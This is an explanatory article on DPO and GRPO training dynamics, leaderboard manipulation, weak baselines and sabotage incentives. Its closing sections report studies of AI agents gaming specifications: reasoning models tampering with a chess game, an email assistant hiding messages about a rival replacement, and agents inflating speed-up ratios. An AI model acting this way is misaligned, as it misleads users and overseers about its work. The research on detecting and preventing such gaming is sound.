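The theory explains only part of what the experiments seem to show. It assumes that the features entering the last layer stay fixed, and Razin and colleagues proved that under this assumption a one-word chosen answer can't lose probability. The theory therefore covers squeezing from the rejected response, but not the changes in hidden states that produced the "No" and "Never" result.

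Im and colleagues looked at which individual tokens lost probability after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO. For most tokens, the log-probability changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. A drop of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token is unaffected.

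This could explain how a model improves while its chosen responses become less likely, since it may only have stopped using a few particular words. N-DPO's penalty mainly reduced these extreme falls and left the overall distribution of token changes much the same. Its gradient gives the most weight to unlikely tokens, where the fall is concentrated. Saini and colleagues instead propose masking frequent tokens, which tie the two gradients together but carry little information about the preference.

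### Where likelihood and quality diverge

Holding up the chosen likelihood and improving the model are separate achievements, and the remedies rank differently on them.

| Remedy | Does the chosen likelihood hold? | Does the model get better? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | It rises, sometimes along with the rejected one | Much better in mathematics, where chosen solutions were correct |
| N-DPO | Roughly constant | Yes, but the method also normalises for length |
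| DPO-Shift | Higher than with DPO | Sometimes, depending on $f$ and the model |
| Reward calibration | More often than without it | Mainly when the original run went badly |
| APO-down | It falls by design | Yes, with weak chosen responses |
| PRO | It rises | Close to or above the better of DPO and KTO |
| SquaredPO | It falls, but less than with DPO | Little gain, but no later decline |
| Filtering by CHES | It rises on the lowest-scoring pairs | More refusals than with an SFT term |
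| SAM on the output layer | It rises | Yes, on three models |

In DPO-Shift, smaller values of $f$ made the chosen answers more likely, yet $f=0.5$ gave the lowest MT-Bench scores of all 16 settings for both models, 6.12 for Llama and 6.15 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models overfitting to the chosen answers and losing the contrast with the rejected ones.

GPT-4-turbo supplied the chosen responses in two of the datasets, revising existing answers for one and writing new answers for the other. The likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses changed in very similar ways during training on the two datasets. But with APO-zero, the average MixEval-Hard score rose after training on the revised answers and fell after training on the new ones. A developer who tracked only the likelihoods would have seen little difference between the run that improved the model and the one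 that made it worse.

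## Group-relative reinforcement learning

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written. For reasoning tasks, the reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this kind of training, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the rewards of the whole group.

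If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *advantage* of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises the log-probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean.

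Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets two answers right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to about +3.46 over the two correct answers and −3.46 over the six wrong ones.

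| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Adding the same constant to all eight rewards changes none of these numbers, so the advantage is a relative score. A correct answer also gets a larger advantage when more of the other answers are wrong, but this doesn't create an incentive to make the other answers worse.

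### Why subtracting the average is harmless in itself

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, $p$ is also the expected reward, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now subtract from every reward a number $b$, called a *baseline*, that doesn't depend on the response. This changes the expected gradient by $-b$ times

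$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities sum to one, so the extra term is zero for any baseline $b$. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing the training objective. The gradient treats the baseline as a constant, so no part of the update is directed at lowering it. In DPO, by contrast, the rejected response's log-probability is part of the loss and has its own gradient.

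GRPO's group mean isn't quite independent of the response, since it includes that response's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only rescales the result. Subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the average of the other $G-1$ rewards. In the example, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and the other seven rewards average 1/7. The difference is 6/7, and 7/8 of that is 0.75, as before.

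Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. Bay and Yearick show that the whole update for a prompt is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and the wrong answers. This has the same form as DPO's $g_c-g_r$. But if one averages over all the groups the model might write, the difference becomes $\nabla p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, so the expected update still points in the direction that raises the chance of a correct answer. The division only changes how much each prompt counts. In large groups, it gives a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time about 2.3 times as much extra weight as one it solves half the time.

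The group mean also provides an estimate of how good the model's usual answers are, which DPO lacks. If a reward model gives graded scores and all eight answers are poor, the best one still becomes more likely, but it is better than what the model normally writes. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems.

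This argument assumes that the current model generated the answers, and it concerns the total probability of correct answers, averaged over many groups. It doesn't guarantee that any particular correct answer becomes more likely, or that an update from one group of eight raises the total.

### Correct steps in wrong answers

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage if the reward depends only on the final answer. So when a single mistake leads to a wrong answer, the correct steps in the response count as wrong too.

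*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GRPO penalizes mostly correct reasoning. The problem asks how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. One response lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when picking the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO lowers the probability of the whole response, even though almost all of its text would belong in a correct solution. In another case, the checker rejected a correct answer because it was in the wrong format.

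Such responses seem to be common. *InT* (2026) located the first error in wrong solutions and found that many correct steps often came before it. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model only on solutions with wrong final answers, and the fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Training on correct solutions worked better, by 5 to 10% across benchmarks. The solutions came from DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model, so some of the gain may come from learning to reason at length rather than from individual correct steps.

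When several responses contain the same step after the same text, their pushes on it add up. In the group with two correct answers, the net weight on the step is

$$3.46\times(\text{share of correct answers with the step}-\text{share of wrong answers with it})$$

If all eight answers begin with the same step, the net weight on that step is zero, which *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) calls shared-prefix cancellation. If one of the two correct answers and four of the six wrong ones contain the step, its net weight is −0.58, and training makes it less likely even if it is sound. Over many groups, the difference between the share of correct answers containing a step and the share of wrong answers containing it is a reasonable guide to whether the step leads to correct answers, but in one group of eight the difference can easily have the wrong sign.

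Most responses affect each other through the network's shared weights, since they don't have long stretches of identical text in common. In DPO, the same coupling means that training against a rejected response can also lower the probability of the chosen one.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues tested how much this coupling matters in single GRPO updates. They had three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) write eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions, and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they updated the original model once and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They then repeated the step with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the model trained only on its correct answers.

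For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a substantial share of the questions became less likely after the GRPO step. For the two Qwen models, many became only slightly more likely. The gains were much larger, often several times as large, when the step used only correct answers. Deng and colleagues call it *lazy likelihood displacement* when the log-probability of a correct answer falls, or rises by less than some small amount $\epsilon$.

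This definition is looser than that of likelihood displacement in DPO, since it includes answers that became more likely. The comparison with training on correct answers only is also weaker evidence than it seems, because such training is almost certain to make those answers more likely. On one of the Qwen models, some questions showed larger gains with the negative advantages than without them, so training on the wrong answers sometimes helped.

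Stronger evidence comes from predicting which questions are affected. Deng and colleagues extend the analysis behind CHES to groups and derive a score that is high when the hidden states of the wrong answers resemble those of the correct ones. On 47 questions for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ten with the highest scores included six of the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two expected by chance.

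*ANCORA* (2026) adds another explanation. Each update directly penalizes only the few wrong answers that the model sampled, out of a usually vast number of possible ones. Correct answers that share structure with those few can then lose probability, while most other wrong answers are hardly affected.

### Reducing the penalty on some tokens

Since only parts of a wrong answer do the damage, Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on those parts. Their method, *negative token hidden reward* (NTHR), gives each token $k'$ in a wrong answer the score

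$$s(k')=\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\;h_k\cdot h_{k'}$$

The sum runs over every token $k$ in the group's correct answers. The vectors $h_k$ and $h_{k'}$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the two tokens, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that lowering the token's probability would also lower the probability of the correct answers. In the problem about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

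To set a threshold, the method scores the tokens of the correct answers in the same way, averages the scores within each correct answer, and takes the lowest average. It then shrinks or zeroes the negative advantage of any token that scores above the threshold. In the one-step experiments, this increased the gains of the correct answers on every question. Doing the same to an equal number of random tokens helped only a little.

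The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR did better each time, but some of the benchmarks are very small. The 3-billion-parameter model's whole gain comes from AMC, where it solved five more of the 40 problems with NTHR than with GRPO. Its total on the other four benchmarks was slightly lower with NTHR.

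Dropping the negative advantages altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 41.1 to 39.8, even though the correct answers had gained much more probability in the one-step tests. A single AIME24 problem accounts for about half of this loss, so the result is weak evidence that wrong answers are useful for training. It does show that training can make correct answers much more likely without making the model more accurate.

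### Collapse in search agents

The effect seems more dangerous when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a search query, reads the retrieved text, then searches again or answers. With plain GRPO, training collapsed within 300 steps for both sizes, whether it started from the base or the instruction-tuned model.

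At first, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat while rewards rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined steadily, but rewards kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply and the gradients grew until training collapsed. In one-step tests on the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the decline also accelerated, and between steps 120 and 140 the correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions tested.

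Right and wrong responses overlap unusually heavily when the model uses search, because the first query can be good even if the final answer is wrong. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO was making these good queries less likely, and the likelihood of the first query fell faster than that of the text that followed. Retrieved text also differs from what the model would write, which lowers the probabilities of the tokens after it. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, so each fall in likelihood can make the next one bigger.

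To stop this, Deng and colleagues add a penalty called LLDS to the GRPO loss. It covers responses with an advantage of zero or more and treats each action, such as a search query, separately. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which the log-probability of token $k$ has fallen since the model wrote the response. The penalty for an action is

$$\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_k)\quad\text{if}\quad\sum_k\Delta_k>0,\qquad\text{and zero otherwise}$$

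If three tokens change by +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, the action as a whole has become more likely and there is no penalty. If they change by +0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, the action has become less likely, and the penalty is 0.3, the sum of the two decreases. The objective therefore penalizes a correct response for losing likelihood, however fast the wrong responses are losing it.

All four models trained stably with a penalty weight of 0.2. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse of the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from about step 200 to step 220. The next table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets. The LLDS-MA variant puts a smaller penalty on falls in the likelihood of the final answer, to encourage more searching.

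| Model | GRPO | With the penalty | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base, LLDS | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15.4% |
| 3B base, LLDS-MA | 0.312 | 0.440 | 41.0% |
| 3B instruction-tuned, LLDS | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31.3% |
| 7B base, LLDS | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |
| 7B instruction-tuned, LLDS | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22.0% |

Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2% for LLDS-MA, but the gain calculated from their scores is 41.0%. The GRPO scores come from earlier work and were measured at the best checkpoint before each collapse, so the gains partly reflect being able to train for longer. PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the baseline, is more stable in this setting. It reached 0.431 on the 7B base model, and LLDS beat that by 11%.

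In the experiments, the likelihood of correct responses began to fall well before the rewards did, which is a good reason to monitor it. The experiments are less conclusive about what caused the collapse, because a penalty on falling likelihoods also limits how fast the model can change, and that might stabilise training whatever the original problem was.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model can do very well when trained only to make wrong answers less likely, which suggests that this kind of training is not mainly harmful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and updated it using either only the wrong answers or only the correct ones. They then measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one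 of $k$ attempts is correct.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone came within a point of GRPO on a single attempt and outperformed GRPO with 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so it solved fewer problems than the untrained model given many attempts. On Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers alone raised Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, against 93.9 for GRPO, while training on correct answers alone didn't improve the model.

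The squeezing effect does little damage here because the model generated the wrong answers itself. They tend to be answers it gives often, so when training lowers their probability, that probability spreads over the alternatives. Once the model stops making a mistake, that mistake disappears from the training data, whereas DPO's rejected responses stay in the dataset.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that a token's logit moves little when the model already gives that token a probability near 1. This protects ordinary grammar and well-established steps in wrong answers. The protection is weaker when the likelihood of good steps has fallen, as it had in the search agents.

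The method depends on the model already having good alternatives. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models. Performance declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Including correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline.

Wrong answers that are nearly right may be both the most useful and the most harmful in training. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, models learned more from plausible wrong answers than from implausible ones. Training on correct answers alone barely lowered the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers. But these answers also share the most with correct solutions, and Deng, Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood of correct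 answers rose least when the wrong answers were nearly correct. This is a reason to penalise the mistaken part of an answer more precisely instead of discarding the whole answer.

### Larger models

The largest direct comparison is *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), which trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. It compared GRPO with RAFT, which trains only on the model's correct responses. GRPO was about 12.6 percentage points more accurate at every size. At 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT scored 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from guessing.

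Wrong responses mattered more for larger models when the task was to rank all the programs. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is an uninformative one, GRPO's lead over RAFT grew from 7.2 points at the smallest model size to 10.8 at the largest. RAFT's reward stopped improving during training on the larger models and sometimes fell. But models trained with the two methods ranked programs about equally well when the incorrect programs were nearly right.

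The 12.6-point lead is far larger than the 1.3 points in mathematics, but the two comparisons differ. Deng, Ren and colleagues kept GRPO's weights for the correct answers and removed only the negative weights. RAFT also removes the group weighting, so it keeps training on prompts that the model already solves every time. Judging programs is also a different skill from writing solutions, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite earlier work in which training only on correct responses reduced performance only slightly.

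DeepSeek's practice suggests that wrong answers remain useful at a much larger scale, as long as they are recent. Developers often generate a large batch of responses and make several updates from it, so the model has changed by the time it trains on the last ones. By then, it may have nearly stopped giving some of the wrong answers in the batch, and the argument about baselines no longer strictly applies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore skips a response if it has a negative advantage and the current model has moved too far from the one that generated it. Responses with a positive advantage are kept regardless of age. The paper argues that "the model benefits the most by learning from its own mistakes", while outdated wrong answers can mislead it. It reports that skipping them made some unstable training runs more stable, but gives no separate measurement of the effect on accuracy.

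Smaller projects have adopted similar limits. *$S^3$-R1* (2026), which trains search agents, caps the penalty on responses with negative advantages. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) stops penalising a wrong response from the point where one of its tokens has become much less likely than it was when the model wrote the response. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this rule removed at most 0.61% of tokens in any training stage, so nearly all of the signal from wrong answers remained.

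## Leaderboards, win rates and agents judged against a rival

AI leaderboards also use the Bradley-Terry model to produce their ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model can climb the ranking because it improves or because its rivals' ratings fall, just as a margin can grow in two ways.

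### How votes become a rating

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe two ways of computing the ratings. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, in which a model with rating $R_a$ beats one with rating $R_b$ with probability

$$W(R_a,R_b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 points means the stronger model has ten-to-one odds of winning, and a gap of 100 points means it wins 64% of the time. As with reward model scores, only the differences between ratings matter.

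Chatbot Arena first used online Elo, a rating system from chess that updates the ratings of the two competing models after every vote. The winner gains $\mu(1-W)$ points, where $W$ is its predicted chance of winning and $\mu$ is a step size, and the loser loses the same number. The site later switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which are fitted to all the votes at once by finding the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Under this method, a new vote can change the order of two models it doesn't involve.

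Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, are compared by vote. A has won 60 of 100 votes against C, B has won 75 of 100 against D, and C has won 60 of 100 against D. No other pairs have met. A 60% share of the votes corresponds to a rating gap of 70 points, and a 75% share to 191 points. Now 30 more people compare C with D, and all vote for C.

| Model | Rating before | Rating after 30 more votes for C over D |
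|---|---|---|
| A | 141 | 211 |
| B | 191 | 191 |
| C | 70 | 141 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

A overtakes B, although nobody has cast a new vote on either. A and B are linked only through C and D, so a wider gap between C and D lifts A relative to B. A appears to rise because the table fixes D's rating at zero. If A's rating were fixed at 141 instead, B would appear to fall to 121, and both versions would fit the votes equally well. On a real leaderboard, most models have been compared with many others, so a single vote has much less effect.

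### Rigging votes between other models

The obvious way to rig such a leaderboard is to recognise one target model's answers and always vote for it, but this is slow. Chatbot Arena had over 190 models, so with random pairing only about 1% of votes would involve the target. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that moving up one place takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

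Researchers have studied a strategy that uses every vote. The voter guesses which two models wrote the answers, then casts the vote that most improves the target's score relative to that of the model ranked one place above it. Because the goal is again a margin, lowering the rival's score helps as much as raising the target's.

Min and colleagues tested this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, to avoid contaminating the live site. With 20,000 rigged votes, voting only for the target raised it by an average of four places, while using every vote raised it by about ten. In one test where the target never appeared in the new comparisons, using every vote still raised it five or six places from 92nd, while the strategies that voted only for the target gained nothing.

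A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a trained classifier to guess the models' identities. The average gain was about five places when the attacker had all the past votes and three with only the published ratings. So the leaderboard was open to this kind of manipulation, but the simulations don't show that anyone did it. Min and colleagues told the site about the risk in September 2024.

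The tested defences helped only partly. One discarded votes in which a model beat a rival with a much higher rating. Even at its strictest setting, it left gains of six or seven places, and it would also discard honest upsets. Another looked for users whose votes differed from the normal pattern, but an attacker could mostly avoid detection by also casting some ordinary votes.

### Choosing which results to publish

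In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers had used Chatbot Arena, drawing on data covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site within a single month before it released Llama 4. A provider could test many variants and publish a score only for the best.

Choosing the highest-rated of several privately tested variants gives an advantage even if all the variants are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. If 27 equal variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. Private testing doesn't make any rival worse, so it differs from the fault in preference training. But it changes the ranking in the same way, and a rival that entered only one model drops below a competitor that is no better.

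Singh and colleagues also found problems with the set of models being compared. The site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed 47 as retired. It never compares new models directly with retired ones, so more of the ratings depend on indirect links like the one between A and B. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, which their developers could train on. In an experiment, raising the share of arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

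The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena, which runs the site, disputed many of the claims. It replied that any provider may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also fairly objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so a gain there isn't a gain on the live leaderboard.

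Arena put the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point figure is plausible. If each variant had 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, its standard error would be about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena and the paper also disagree about the share of data that went to open models, but this seems to be mostly a difference in definitions. Arena gave 40.9%, while the paper's figures for open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source ones (8.9%) add up to 38.6%.

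In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main point, which was that a developer could still test dozens of variants, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the finding about 27 variants.

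The two sides proposed different remedies. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, which would remove the luck from the winning score. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, which would also show readers how many attempts a high score took.

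### Win rates and weak baselines

A win rate against a single opponent is simpler than a rating system, but it depends heavily on the opponent. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model that wins 64% of the time against one opponent would win 85% against another rated 200 points lower. A researcher can therefore raise a model's win rate by choosing a weaker opponent, which has the same effect as making the original one worse.

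McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common this is in research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe, among other things, how fluids move. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so a new method is useful mainly if it is faster. They found 82 articles that compared a new method's speed with a standard method's. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, and another two may have.

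A common mistake was to compare methods at different accuracies. A standard solver might take 100 seconds on a fine grid and one second on a coarser, less accurate one, so comparing those two runs would show a 100-fold speedup even though the method is the same. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also require an efficient numerical method as the baseline, because the best method for an equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

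They repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines. The table shows four of them.

| Equation | Reported result for machine learning | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Advection in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation in one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
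| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger baseline beat the machine learning method. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited articles and simple geometries, so the ten are not a random sample. Their count of 60 depends on their judgement of which methods are efficient, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

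McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines on a lack of expertise in numerical methods and on incentives that favour positive results, not on deliberate sabotage. Journals and readers reward a large speed-up, and a weak baseline is one way to get it. Researchers also seem to leave out comparisons they would lose. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a baseline, 61 reported speed or the computation required in the abstract, but only 5 of 60 articles about a type of neural network known to be slower than standard methods did so.

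The same problem has appeared in tests of AI-written code. KernelBench has 250 tasks in which a model rewrites operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, as faster programs for graphics chips. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the PyTorch baseline ran without a hardware feature that users can turn on with one line of code. They turned it on and added hidden tests to catch programs that worked only on the original test inputs.

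GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. On the tasks that combine several operations, the stronger baseline alone cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further only to 0.85. None of the seven models tested in May 2026 beat the stronger baseline on average. Each model answered a single prompt, with five attempts per task, so these results are weak evidence about newer models or about agents that can test and revise their code.

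The remedy is to publish a strong baseline and explain why it is strong. McGreivy and Hakim recommend trying several standard methods and comparing against the best. They also suggest that journals accept some studies before the results are known, and that funders set challenge problems with an agreed baseline or none. Reviewers rarely have time to build a good baseline, but AI can now do some of the work. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used language models to build simple competitors to published deep learning methods. It measures the share of a method's gain over a trivial predictor that the simple baseline recovers. If the trivial predictor scores 50, the simple baseline 80 and the published method 90, that share is 75%. Across the tasks tested, the simple baselines recovered much of the gain.

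### The economics of sabotage

Economists have studied how contestants can lower the comparator more directly, by harming each other. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output, if the workers are risk neutral. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) is a standard reference for what changes when workers can sabotage each other.

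A small model shows the problem. Two workers compete for a promotion. Each chooses an amount of effort $e$, which raises their own output, and an amount of sabotage $s$, which lowers the other's. The first worker's lead is

$$(e_1-s_2)-(e_2-s_1)+\text{luck}=(e_1+s_1)-(e_2+s_2)+\text{luck}$$

Effort and sabotage add to the lead in exactly the same way. Suppose the promotion is worth $V$, and one more unit of lead raises the chance of winning it by $g$. If effort costs $e^2/2$ and sabotage costs $ks^2/2$, each worker does best with

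$$e=gV,\qquad s=\frac{gV}{k}$$

Both still win half the time, and each produces $gV(1-1/k)$ apart from luck. When sabotage is harder than effort, say $k=4$, it cancels a quarter of the effort. When the two are equally hard ($k=1$), sabotage cancels all of the effort, and a bigger prize makes both workers try harder without raising output.

Sabotage therefore requires that contestants can affect each other and that doing harm is easy enough. It increases with the size of the prize. It is less worthwhile when there are many rivals, because harming one of them barely improves the saboteur's rank. If contestants can't affect each other, $s$ is zero and ranking them does no damage of this kind, just as a fixed comparator makes a relative training objective safe.

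Evidence from football fits the model. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied a change in league incentives meant to encourage attacking play. They compared how teams behaved in the league with how the same teams behaved in a competition whose incentives had not changed. Teams put more effort into attack but also committed much more sabotage, and overall scoring didn't change.

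A laboratory experiment, also titled *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that effort and sabotage increased with the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay. Participants sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage". The simple model can't explain this drop, since the word changes neither the prize nor the cost of sabotage, so people's sense of what is acceptable must matter too.

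### Agents that can reach the comparator

An AI agent that can run commands and edit files may have access to whatever it competes against. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models playing against a chess engine tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard this as evidence from a single toy setting, and they built eight others to test models more broadly.

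One of them puts a model in competition with a possible replacement. The model is an email assistant that decides which messages its user should read. In one message, a colleague recommends switching to a better email assistant. In a control version, the colleague recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. If the model hides the first message more often than the second, it is probably keeping the user from learning about a rival.

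Every tested model gamed at least some of the eight settings, but the email setting wasn't among the three with the highest average rates. The measure counts negative differences as zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate. The experiment is therefore more useful as a design for detecting the behaviour than as evidence that it is common.

Coding agents can do something similar when their score is a speed-up ratio, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. If the reference takes 10 seconds and the agent's program takes 5, the ratio is 2. Cutting the agent's program to 2.5 seconds doubles the ratio, and so does slowing the reference to 20 seconds.

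*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) documents agents tampering with such measurements. The benchmark gives agents realistic multi-step tasks and records whether they take illegitimate shortcuts. In one recorded chain of reasoning, an agent noted that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster, and judged this simpler than rewriting the algorithm. This attempt to inflate the ratio did not necessarily involve slowing the reference program.

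Designers of other tests do guard against a slowed reference. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) covers agents that write programs for graphics chips. It describes a system that restores the required settings before timing the reference and rejects programs that alter the timer or the reference code. These precautions show that the designers considered the attack possible, but not that they had seen it succeed.

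Thaman's results suggest that agents, like the workers in the model, respond to how hard honest work is compared with the alternative. Across 13 models, the rate of illegitimate shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When the tasks became harder but offered the same shortcuts, the rate rose for all 13 models. It reached 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models, but those two increases are too small to be reliable on their own.

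### Keeping the comparator out of reach

Thaman made shortcuts harder to take by separating the grader and its files more strictly from the agent, restricting which files the agent could read, checking intermediate steps and randomising some of the data. Together these changes cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Separating the grader was the most effective single change and cut the rate to 3.8%. The figures cover every kind of shortcut, so they don't show how much each measure protects a comparator.

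Instructions help less reliably. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit specific features of a task substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. If an agent could alter the reference it is judged against, it is safer to measure that reference beforehand, in an environment the agent can't touch, and store the result.

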